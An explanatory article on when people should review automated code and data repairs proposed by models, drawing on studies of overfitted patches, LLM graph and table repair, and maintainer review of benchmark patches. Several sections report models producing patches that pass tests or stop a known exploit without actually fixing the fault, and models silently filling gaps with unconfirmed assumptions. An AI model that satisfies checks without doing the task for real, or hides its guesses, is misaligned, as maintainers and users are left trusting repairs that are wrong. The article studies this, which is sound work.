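# Human review of automated repairs: when should a person validate or refine a change proposed by a model?

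## What is an automated repair, and where can a person step in?

An automated repair is a change to code or data that a program proposes in order to remove a known fault. The field has two main branches. Program repair deals with bugs in software, and the proposed change is a patch, meaning an edit to the source code. Data repair deals with tables and graphs that break a rule, and the proposed change is an edit to their contents, such as a new zip code for a customer. (A graph here is a store of facts in the form of things and links: a patient, a drug, and a link between them for "takes".)

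Program repair and data repair both need a standard for what counts as correct. In *Automatic Software Repair*, Monperrus (2018) defines a bug as a gap between what a program did and what somebody expected of it. That expectation is the specification, which can be a formal document or simply a user's objection that a number on the screen is wrong. Most program repair relies on tests, each of which pairs an input with the output the program should produce. Data repair usually relies on constraints, which are rules that the records must satisfy.

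In *Guided Data Repair*, Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues (2011) use the example of a table of customers in Indiana, with a rule that ties the zip code 46391 to the town of Westville. One row pairs 46391 with Fort Wayne. A repair program can change the town to Westville, or it can keep the town and change the zip code to 46825, which belongs to Fort Wayne. Either edit satisfies every rule. But the customer has only one address, so at least one of the edits puts false information in the database.

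Each of those edits is a candidate repair, meaning one that has been proposed but not yet accepted. Both are valid, because each removes the violation that the program detected. Likewise, a valid patch is one that passes the available tests. A correct repair must also restore what was intended or true. Terdalkar, Bonifati and Mauri (2025), in *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models*, make the same distinction for graphs and count a repair as correct only if it exactly matches a known right answer. They had the right answers because they had planted the errors. The owner of a live database has no known answers to check against, which is the basic reason to involve a person. Terdalkar and colleagues suggest that people with domain expertise "validate and refine" what the models propose. Validating a candidate means accepting or rejecting it as it stands, while refining it means changing the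 candidate, or the criteria it must meet, before anyone accepts it.

### One bug, from complaint to fix

*Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (Böhme, Geethal and Pham, 2019) uses a small bug as an example. A programmer had to write a function that takes the three side lengths of a triangle and returns 1 if it is equilateral, 2 if it is isosceles, 3 if all sides differ and 4 if no such triangle exists. To check that all three sides are equal, he wrote `a == b == c`. The computer evaluates this from left to right, not as the mathematical statement that all three are equal. It compares `a` with `b`, gets 1 for true or 0 for false, and then compares that result with `c`. For sides 2, 2, 2, it compares 1 with 2, so the check fails and the function returns 2, for isosceles.

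Somebody first has to detect the fault. Say a user tries 2, 2, 2, sees the wrong answer and reports it. The report, together with the output she expected, makes a failing test. This gives the repair program information it can't get any other way, but one failing test is not much. Böhme and colleagues therefore built a tool, Learn2Fix, that generates similar inputs (3, 3, 3, or 2, 2, 1) and runs the faulty program on them. The user answers whether each result shows the bug, without having to read any code. From her answers the tool learns a formula that predicts which inputs trigger the bug, and as the formula improves, she has to judge a smaller share of the new inputs. In their experiments, fewer than 20 questions were enough for a reasonably accurate formula.

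Next the repair program proposes candidate patches. Older tools first rank lines of code by how likely they are to be faulty, putting lines that run often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones at the top. They then try edits at those lines, one after another. Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) call this loop generate-and-validate in their survey *Program Repair*, where "validate" means running the tests and involves no person. A language model can instead write the patch directly. With either method, a person can set criteria beforehand, for instance by naming the faulty line or ruling out changes to some files.

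Suppose the program proposes three replacements for the faulty condition: `a == 2`, `b == c`, and `a == b && b == c`, where `&&` means "and". If the reported failure is the only test, all three pass the automatic checks. The first is valid but absurd, since it classifies any triangle with a first side of 2 as equilateral. Böhme and colleagues use this patch to illustrate the danger.

A real test suite also contains tests that the faulty program already passed. According to Monperrus, the failing test detects the bug, and the passing ones guard against new bugs that the repair might introduce. In this example, the guard is the input 2, 2, 3. The table shows what the function returns under each patch, including for 3, 2, 2, an input that is not in the suite.

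| Condition in the patch | 2, 2, 2 (should return 1) | 2, 2, 3 (should return 2) | 3, 2, 2 (should return 2; not in the suite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a == 2` | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `b == c` | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| `a == b && b == c` | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The guard removes `a == 2` but leaves `b == c`, which gives a wrong answer for 3, 2, 2, an input that the original program handled correctly. Tests used this way automatically filter out candidates before a person sees them, but only for the behavior the tests cover. A person can improve the filter at this stage without looking at any patches. Adding 3, 2, 2 to the suite takes a few seconds and removes `b == c`.

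Without that extra test, both survivors go to review. In most software projects, a proposed change arrives as a pull request, which contains the edit and a place to discuss it before anyone merges it into the project. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, then reads it. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, point out that the pull request also records why a change was made and who approved it, and lets outsiders without access to the code propose one. The maintainer who reads `b == c` can reject it, which is validating, or she can refine it by adding the missing `a == b` herself or sending the patch back with a new test. These options differ in how much work they take and in what they catch. Maintainers also consider things the tests don't check, including whether a change fits the project's conventions, design and architecture (*An Empirical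 Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, 2026).

Then somebody applies the repair. For a patch, this means merging it and shipping the software. In a database, applying one repair can change the remaining suggestions. Yakout and colleagues' system writes each confirmed edit to the database immediately and rechecks the rules, because a new zip code, for example, can break a rule that the old one satisfied. It also discards pending suggestions that no longer make sense and generates new ones.

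The last stage is monitoring, where a person can audit a sample of repairs after the fact and reverse the bad ones. This takes far less reading than checking every repair beforehand, but it suits only faults whose damage is reversible. If `b == c` got through, a user would eventually enter 3, 2, 2 and complain. Her complaint would supply the missing test case, but too late for anyone who had already relied on the answer.

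### Precision and recall

Precision and recall describe how well a batch of repairs turned out. For data repair, Yakout and colleagues define precision as the number of values corrected divided by the number changed, and recall as the number corrected divided by the number that were originally wrong.

Suppose a table has 10 wrong values and a program changes 8 of them. It corrects 6 and replaces the other 2 with different wrong values. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

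If a reviewer rejects the 2 bad changes, precision rises to 100% because all 6 remaining changes are right. Recall stays at 60% because rejecting a bad repair doesn't fix the error. If she instead replaces the 2 bad values with the true ones, recall also rises, to 80%. If she rejects the 2 bad changes but also rejects a good one by mistake, precision is still 100% (5 out of 5), but recall falls from 60% to 50%. A project that tracks only precision will miss this last kind of error.

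### Users were involved before language models

According to Monperrus, repair from tests goes back to the mid-1990s, when Stumptner and Wotawa tried it on a toy programming language. GenProg, from the University of Virginia, later applied the idea to large C programs by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same code. Its largest evaluation reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, a result that other researchers later questioned. The aim was mostly full automation, but researchers kept bringing users back in because several different edits can satisfy the same rules and tests. In Yakout and colleagues' data-repair system, the user could confirm a suggested value, reject it, or keep the old one. Because automatic methods produce far more suggestions than a user can check, the system chose which ones to show and learned from the answers. On a table of hospital visits, about 1,000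 checked edits delivered roughly 90% of the possible improvement in quality. The user was simulated and always gave the true answer, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. Real users are also less patient. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller and Gao, 2021) surveyed 103 software practitioners and found that 72% were willing to review machine-made patches, and 72% would look at no more than five before losing trust or interest.

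Language models have widened the range of faults that programs can try to repair. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers 66 systems from 2022 onwards and describes a quick move from bugs inside a single function to whole code repositories and real security holes. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives for his terminal software involve AI, and reports that within a year AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. The number of proposed changes has also grown. Agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, drafted over 40% of the pull requests opened on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March; the September count was 110 million, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September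 GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Those counts include new features as well as repairs, and nobody has published the split. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that the backlog of the database project Apache DataFusion grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and observes that creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one. Treude and Baltes found the same complaint in 35 of the 50 blog posts, policies and announcements they collected, more than any other. Vendors, some of which sell review tools, wrote 22 of the 50, but maintainers and independent developers also made the complaint.

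### The question

A maintainer can read every candidate repair if there are only a handful a week, but with hundreds she has to decide which ones to review, based on whether a person's attention would improve the outcome enough to justify the time.

A reviewer's contribution should be measured against what would have happened without her. If she approves a correct patch that would have been applied anyway, the code is the same, however carefully she read it. She improves the result when she blocks or fixes a wrong repair, or keeps a good one that a filter would have discarded. She can also make the result worse by rejecting a correct repair or introducing an error while trying to improve it. Review takes her time, leaves the original fault live for longer, and keeps her from reviewing other candidates.

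In the triangle example, the reviewer can prevent a new bug by checking `b == c`, but checking `a == b && b == c` would change nothing. Both patches passed the same two tests, so she can't tell from the results which to review first. Any rule for choosing what she reviews has to use what is known beforehand: how much the tests cover, how much damage a wrong repair would do at that location, and how often similar candidates have been wrong. The rule also has to account for the chance that she will read the bad patch and approve it.

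## Why can several repairs all look right?

A violated rule shows that some recorded values can't all be correct, but not which of them is wrong. One row of the Indiana customer table therefore had two valid repairs, one to the town and one to the zip code.

A check can fail at one field when the mistake is in another. Suppose a form requires anyone who ticks "employed" to name an employer, and one person ticks the box and leaves the employer blank. The software reports the blank field, but the tick may be the mistake. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026) makes the general point that when one value makes another field mandatory, changing either may remove the violation.

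Sometimes the data is correct and the rule is wrong. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, has about 6 million violations of its rules on which types of things a link may connect. *WiCleanData* (2026) describes one false alarm, in which an entry for an animal named Max lists the film *The Mask* as a notable work. That is true, but the rule doesn't allow for animals. Deleting the entry would clear the violation but lose a true fact.

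### The allergy example

The choice of repair matters more in an example from Terdalkar and colleagues. A graph of medical records contains three links: a patient takes a medicine, the medicine contains an ingredient, and the patient is allergic to that ingredient. A rule forbids all three from occurring together, so deleting any one of them satisfies the rule.

The deletions have very different consequences for the patient. If a program deletes a real allergy, the next doctor gets no warning. If it deletes a real ingredient from the medicine's entry, every other patient with that allergy loses the warning as well. If it deletes the link to the medicine, the record no longer shows a drug that the patient is taking. All three links may also be true and the doctor may have made a mistake. In that case the prescription has to change, and any deletion hides the danger.

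Terdalkar and colleagues never treated the link between patient and medicine as the error, so that every conflict would have one right answer. They took artificial patient records, added the true ingredients of each medicine from a standard drug catalog, and then planted false ingredients and allergies, which produced 165 conflicts. If they had planted the ingredient, the correct repair was to delete the ingredient link. If the ingredient was genuine, they treated the allergy as the error.

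Six open models small enough to run on a laptop proposed repairs. Each answer received separate scores for format (whether a program could read it), validity, and accuracy (the study's term for correctness).

In some settings, validity and accuracy were almost unrelated. In one, the prompt described each conflict in a fixed English sentence and included two short sample repairs. Google's gemma2 removed every conflict but never made the correct edit. Mistral removed 98% of the conflicts, also without making a correct edit. In all but two cases, Microsoft's phi4 failed by deleting the record that the patient takes the medicine, which was the only link that was always true.

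The best accuracy in any setting was 0.38, from a small version of deepseek-r1, which is close to the one in three expected from choosing among the three links at random. Terdalkar and colleagues warn that a model may find the right repair by chance. In one transcript that ended in a correct repair, deepseek-r1 reasoned that the ingredient link might be wrong because the patient was allergic to the ingredient, but an allergy doesn't affect what the tablet contains. Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. Gemma2 scored 0.32 with one short sample repair and 0 with two, and the researchers noticed that models tended to copy the samples.

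In the study, the main causes of failure fall into three types. The first is making too many edits. Llama3.2 averaged almost nine operations per conflict, where one would do. The second is inventing changes. For example, mistral made the right deletion but also added made-up changes elsewhere in the graph. The third is failing to choose a repair, as phi4 sometimes listed several options without selecting one. This counted as failure because the study's goal was repair without a person. A pharmacist reviewing the answer would probably find a list of options more useful than a single repair that deletes the wrong link.

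### Larger models and the smallest repair

These were laptop-size models from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But much larger models also produce repairs that are valid but not correct. Lin and Fierro (2025), in *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems*, planted 144 faults in graphs of building equipment and gave the faulty graphs to four of the large models available in January 2025. They also ran a solver, a program that uses logic to search for the repair with the fewest edits.

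| Repair method | Faults | Valid repairs | Repairs matching the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma2 (9 billion parameters) | 165 allergy conflicts | 100% | 0% |
| deepseek-r1 (7 billion) | 165 allergy conflicts | 84% | 38% |
| Fewest-edits solver | 144 building faults | 97% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion), best setup | 144 building faults | 92% | 68% |

The solver was better than Llama at satisfying the rules but less than half as good at restoring the original graph. One reason was a technical limitation that kept it from reconnecting an item to certain existing parts of the graph. Matching the original is also a strict standard, and some repairs that didn't match may have been reasonable. But even when the solver listed every repair that tied for the fewest edits, the right one was missing in a third of the cases.

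Choosing the smallest change is a traditional way to select among valid repairs. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (Lin, Fierro and colleagues, 2027) shows how this choice can be wrong. In its example, a rule requires every heating and cooling zone to connect to exactly one air-handling unit, the machine that sends conditioned air into the ducts, but the path between the two is missing from the damaged graph. Adding one link would satisfy the rule. However, the building's equipment schedule lists a variable air volume box on that path, a device that controls how much air the zone gets. The correct repair adds the box, its connection points and the links between them. The smallest repair omits the box, and a reviewer couldn't detect the omission from the graph alone.

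In this study, Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, produced a graph that satisfied every rule in all but 6 of 960 repair runs. But when it had only the graph and the rules to work from, its F1 score was between 0.49 and 0.66, measured by comparing its edits with those that would undo the planted damage. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

### Documents can settle it, if the program reads the right ones

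The missing box was in the equipment schedule, so the obvious remedy is to let the program read the documents. Lin and colleagues added a second agent that searched point lists, schedules and drawings to answer the repair agent's questions. They tested this on a real laboratory at the US standards agency NIST, using its original engineering documents, and on a five-room prototype, for which they wrote the documents themselves. They grouped the faults by the kind of information needed to repair them and generated 80 cases for each group in each building, with 2 to 35 planted faults per case.

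| Building | What the repair mostly needs | F1 without documents | Median change with documents | Share of cases where the router allowed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Facts that documents usually state, such as what a sensor measures | 0.488 | +0.357 | 53% |
| Laboratory | The right term in the graph's vocabulary | 0.618 | +0.043 | 74% |
| Laboratory | Connecting structure that the rules require | 0.639 | −0.126 | 37% |
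| Prototype | Facts that documents usually state | 0.663 | +0.080 | 62% |
| Prototype | The right term in the graph's vocabulary | 0.627 | +0.051 | 57% |
| Prototype | Connecting structure that the rules require | 0.595 | +0.035 | 52% |

Access to the helper improved 77 of 80 cases involving documented facts in the laboratory, but worsened 67 of 80 involving connecting structure in the same building. In one of these failures, a damper (a flap that regulates airflow) had lost the link to its connection point, which was still in the graph. Without documents, the agent searched the graph for "Damper 14" and found the connection point. With documents, it queried the helper, which identified the damper's inlet as a return-air duct. The agent then searched the graph for "return air duct" and similar phrases, found nothing, and created a second connection point that doesn't exist in the building.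 The documents were accurate, but the graph used different terms for the equipment.

Lin and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small program that decides for each group of related violations whether the agent may consult the helper. To get training cases with known answers, they deliberately damaged a correct graph, then ran every repair twice, with and without the helper. They used the results to fit two models, one predicting the F1 score with the helper and the other without it. The only input to each model was the types of link involved in the violations. The router allows access when the predicted score is higher with the helper.

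The router used less computation than constant access in all six groups of cases. Its repairs were better in four groups, with no clear difference in the other two. They were also better than repairs made with no access in five groups. The exception was connecting structure in the laboratory, where the router limited the harm but would have done better to refuse every time. In all six groups, it also beat a router that allowed access at random at the same rate. Lin and colleagues then asked a language model to make the same decision from the same information. The model allowed access for at least 99% of the groups of violations, which is almost the same as constant access.

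The router has to be trained separately for each building. One type of link, which records whether a duct carries air or a pipe carries water, raised the predicted benefit of documents in the prototype and lowered it in the laboratory. Training also requires a graph that somebody already trusts, and many owners of messy data don't have one. When the helper returned nothing useful, the researchers couldn't tell whether it had searched badly, which better software could improve, or the documents didn't contain the fact.

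### What a model remembers

A model can also draw on facts it learned in training. For the allergy conflict, it might recall what the medicine contains. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) tested how far repairs depend on this kind of memory. They replaced the names in public tables of hospitals, films and beers that researchers often use to test data cleaning. One version used invented names made of English words, and another used meaningless syllables. The errors stayed in the same cells.

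On the hospital table, most errors are characters overwritten with an "x". In the columns that identify a hospital, such as name, address and phone number, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 score was 0.88 with the real names, 0.50 with word names and 0.16 with syllable names. Even on the syllable version, it could still find most of the damaged cells, with a detection F1 of 0.73, but it couldn't work out what they should contain. Two other commercial models lost about as much. Yang and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized rows of the test tables, so the models seem to have relied on general knowledge of real hospitals and of English spelling.

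The film table shows two ways a repair can fail. In 190 rows, a film's identifier in one database had been replaced by its web name from another, so that `american_ultra` stood where `tt3316948` belonged. DeepSeek restored 78 of these identifiers when the films had their real titles and none when the titles were invented, because a random number can't be worked out from an invented title. The same rows had a range of three years in place of the release year, and the middle year was right in 167 of them (88%). Inventing new titles didn't change these ranges, but accuracy on the year fell from 91% to 18%, mostly because the model now picked the first year, and the prompt didn't say which to prefer. A person who knew how the table was made could have repaired the year in those 167 rows with one instruction to take the middle year.

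Yang and colleagues sort errors by the evidence that remains. Some are reversible from what is in the cell, like a city and state run together. Some are constrained, because candidates or patterns narrow the choice, as with the years. Others are underdetermined, because the needed value is nowhere in the input. Whether an error is underdetermined depends on how much of the table is in the input. The models worked on 20 rows at a time, each about a different hospital. TabClean, a cleaner that writes programs, had access to the whole table, where other rows about the same hospital contained the missing values, and it scored at least 0.96 on every version. It scored close to zero on the identifying columns of the film table, where the other rows don't help.

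Models can also replace correct data with facts from memory. In another test, the researchers assigned new directors to well-known films and treated the assigned names as the values to preserve. For example, the table listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed. Under an ordinary cleaning prompt, the four commercial models changed 68% to 100% of these entries back to the real director. When the prompt told them to trust the table over their own knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol changed none of the 57 entries, but Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23. Restoring Morel's name sounds like an improvement to a film database, but the same habit would be dangerous with records that are meant to differ from common knowledge, such as a hospital's own stock list or a patient's unusual dose.

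Accuracy scores can mislead when the reference data contains errors. In this study, the supposedly correct version of Rayyan, a table of medical articles, contains dates that a spreadsheet appears to have garbled, with 1/1/13 turned into 1/13/01. TabClean got credit for 461 repairs on that table, but 434 of them reproduced the garbled dates. DeepSeek got no credit for correcting a journal's serial number to match the PubMed database.

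### What a person can add

The allergy conflict involves a public fact, what the medicine contains, and a private one, whether this patient is allergic to it. A drug catalog lists the ingredients, and a large model may well have learned them. Terdalkar and colleagues note that the allergy needs outside confirmation, which might come from a test result, an old chart or the patient. The catalog alone was enough in their experiment because they had decided that a genuine ingredient meant a false allergy. A real clinic can't assume that, so even if the ingredient is genuine, somebody still has to find out whether the allergy is too and, if it is, change the prescription.

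*LLM+Graph@VLDB'2025 Workshop Summary* (Fang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Angela Bonifati, one of the researchers behind the allergy study, argued in a 2025 keynote that ambiguity makes human involvement necessary in graph repair. Her group has also built a system in which users repair graphs together. The building results suggest that her claim is too broad, since documents resolved many of the ambiguities there. A person is necessary when the deciding fact is not in the model, the database or any document the program can reach, and that person has to know the fact. A database administrator looking at the allergy conflict has no more information about the patient than the model does.

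People who know the answer don't always volunteer it. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 participants play an operator who knows facts that a planning program lacks. When the program proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. In the allergy example, answering only "no" to deleting the medicine would still leave two candidates.

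### Would a better model still need to ask?

Models have improved enormously since early 2025, and a system that reads documents well and knows most public facts will face fewer cases where several repairs look right. But better models won't eliminate these cases, because skill doesn't help when nothing narrows the choice. The syllable version of the hospital table shows both effects. Its invented names used only 24 syllables, so anyone who spotted the pattern could recover 95 of the damaged names. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, while the other three commercial models restored between 8 and 12. Another 97 errors were in numbers, which had no such pattern. GPT-6.1-Sol had no advantage there, repairing 6 while the others repaired between 5 and 11.

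Suppose the data available to a program fits two situations equally well, one with a false ingredient link and one with a false allergy record. Any repair it chooses will be wrong in one of them. If 60% of past conflicts came from a false ingredient link, the best policy is to delete that link every time, which is right in 60% of cases. A more capable program can't beat 60% without another fact. Comparing several models' answers might show that more than one repair is plausible, but it wouldn't supply the patient's history.

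Tang and colleagues give a way to calculate whether a missing fact matters. For each possible plan, they calculate the loss if the fact holds and the loss if it doesn't, and keep the worse of the two. Losses run from 0 for the best plan to 1 for one that can't work. The value of the fact is the lowest of these worst-case losses across all plans. In the allergy conflict, if a wrong deletion has a loss of 1, deleting the ingredient link and deleting the allergy both have a worst-case loss of 1. Neither choice is safe, so the missing fact has the highest possible value. The tablet's color has a value of 0 because the right repair is the same whatever the color.

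Their experiment also separates missing skill from missing information, though on planning tasks rather than repairs. Four models made plans, such as delivery schedules and staff rosters, either with every relevant fact provided or with some facts available only by asking. Between 5% and 28% of first plans were unworkable when the models had all the facts, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, planned almost perfectly with all the facts, but its average loss rose from 0.03 to 0.60 when it had to ask. It asked about eight questions per task, but often not the ones that mattered.

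*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in tasks closer to repair. The researchers removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 software and database tasks, and let models ask for them. Given every detail, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39% and 9%. These are spring 2026 models, and newer ones may ask better questions. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the results can't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

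Cases with several plausible repairs may be less common in code than the benchmark suggests. *LHAW* (2026) also tested models on tasks with missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the software tasks within three attempts and did no better when it could ask questions, while GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points from asking and reached 91%. A code repository contains a lot of evidence about what its developers intended, in tests, comments and neighboring functions, so a capable model can often infer what the request left out. By contrast, a patient's record may contain no clue about whether an old allergy entry was a typing error.

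Success rates can also hide missing information, because some guesses turn out right. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) gave nine models office tasks with missing, redundant or contradictory instructions. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of the successful results depended on an assumption the model had not confirmed. These gaps are hard for the model to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request contains both meanings in its wording, whereas a missing fact about the case leaves no trace, and a model can fill it in without saying so. A rule violation shows that something is wrong, but a valid repair removes that signal whether or not the guess behind it was right.

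## How often are software patches that pass their checks still wrong?

Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could test, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong for other inputs, as `b == c` was for the triangle with sides 3, 2, 2. Researchers call this overfitting because the patch fits the tests that guided the repair without fixing the bug.

People write overfitted patches too. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder that the user chooses. A malicious archive can contain a file named `../escape.txt`, where `..` means "one folder up", so the library writes that file outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the project added a check, which in simplified form is:

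```
if (!path.startsWith(target)) reject();
```

If the chosen folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the check works like this:

| Name in the archive | Where the file would land | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | Accepts it, correctly |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | Rejects it, correctly |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Accepts it, wrongly |

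The function `startsWith` compares characters, not folders, so a check for paths starting with `/tmp/x/target` also accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. Checking for `/tmp/x/target/`, with a slash at the end, fixes this. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project took more than nine years to make that correction. Anyone who reran the reported attack after the 2016 fix would have seen the attack fail.

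A patch can also pass its checks while blocking valid input. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a crash in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. For the call `range(9.9, [])`, where the second endpoint is an empty list, PHP wrongly treated both endpoints as text and crashed. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides how to treat the endpoints. A defensive patch instead leaves that condition alone and raises an error just before the crash if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's older tests. But the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which should work because PHP normally converts the text '0' to a number. It therefore fails a test for this call that the developers added with their fix.

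### When the main check is a known attack

Overfitting is a particular risk with security patches, because the main check is often whether one known attack still works. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system in which one agent writes a patch and another attacks the patched program. They ran it on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit for the same weakness after the patch had blocked the original one. The attacker had a limited budget, so some patches it failed to break may also have had gaps.

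Le and colleagues collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects, along with the tests that each project's developers had written for the real fix. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time. So about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests.

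*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in success under stricter checks, testing 11 agents on 213 tasks in C and C++. The best three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. That rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the patches were tested on other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and to about half when the program also had to keep working properly on harmless inputs.

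These tasks were deliberately harder than average. Shen and colleagues had noticed that agents tend to patch the place where a program crashes, even when the mistake is somewhere else, so they chose only bugs whose real fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. In one example, from the programming language mruby, the compiler packs a function's arguments incorrectly and the program crashes later, when it tries to read them. An agent added a check at the point of the crash. That stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still packed the arguments incorrectly, so a similar call could still crash the program and some others would silently return wrong answers.

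Fuller tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete work passes, while others have tests that require details nobody asked for, so working solutions fail. Developers' tests carry the same risk because they reflect one project's design choices, so a reasonable fix can fail them. Le and colleagues also report a case in which an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the developers' test file.

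Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study of patches from Claude Code and from a leading team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a security competition. Between 16% and 38% of those patches were still wrong, even though the systems could pass every automatic check.

### What maintainers would merge

For most bugs, which aren't security holes, the usual standard is whether a maintainer would merge the patch. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the gap between that standard and passing the tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects and counts an issue as solved if the patch passes the tests.

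METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The main analysis used only patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as failures. METR also included 47 human-written patches for the same kind of issue, all of which the projects had merged. The reviewers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones.

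The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub by their usual standards, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks because the code was an old version, so METR told them the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them not to object to missing tests, which favored the models.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their own projects had once merged. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to something they could merge, and projects' standards change over time. Still, this acceptance rate makes it hard to treat one maintainer's rejection as proof that a patch is wrong.

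METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 50 of 100 issues and maintainers accept 17 of them. Dividing 17 by 0.68 gives 25, so the adjusted gap is 25 percentage points, and half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. The actual gap, averaged across the five models, was 24.2 points after adjustment and 34.9 before. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

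The adjustment is rough. It assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as a good patch from a person, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. The gap in the example above would then be between 19 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

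The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs of their own. Others solved it but broke something else in the project. The rest worked, as far as the maintainers could tell, but had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality.

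A clumsy patch that restores the intended behavior is still a correct repair, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how often repairs are wrong. But missing finishing touches don't explain the whole gap. When METR counted a patch as a success if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores.

In METR's study, each model had one attempt at each issue and couldn't revise its patch after feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise theirs. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers may have recognized some of the old human patches. The study includes no models released after late 2025.

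The models might have done worse on new issues, because they may have seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified in training. Its fixes have been public for years, and OpenAI found that the benchmark has contamination problems. Shen and colleagues found signs of this in security patching, where about 25% of agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' historical fixes.

### Hard, recent vulnerabilities

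Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tried to avoid that problem by using new bugs. Their study, published in August 2026, was the first from a security research group at 1Password, a password manager company. The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities made public between late March and mid-May 2026, in Linux, Chrome, the Exim mail server, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Each official fix involved several files, functions or code paths.

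Two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the patches. The researchers varied how much the models could do (a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, or free exploration) and what the prompt told them. Some prompts included wrong information about the cause or the fix, to imitate a mistaken bug report. Running every combination 20 times produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, and analyzed the remaining 6,080.

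According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the patches fixed the vulnerability without otherwise changing the program's behavior. Another 20.1% fixed it but also changed behavior they should have preserved, for instance by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. Leaving it open was far more common than adding a new one.

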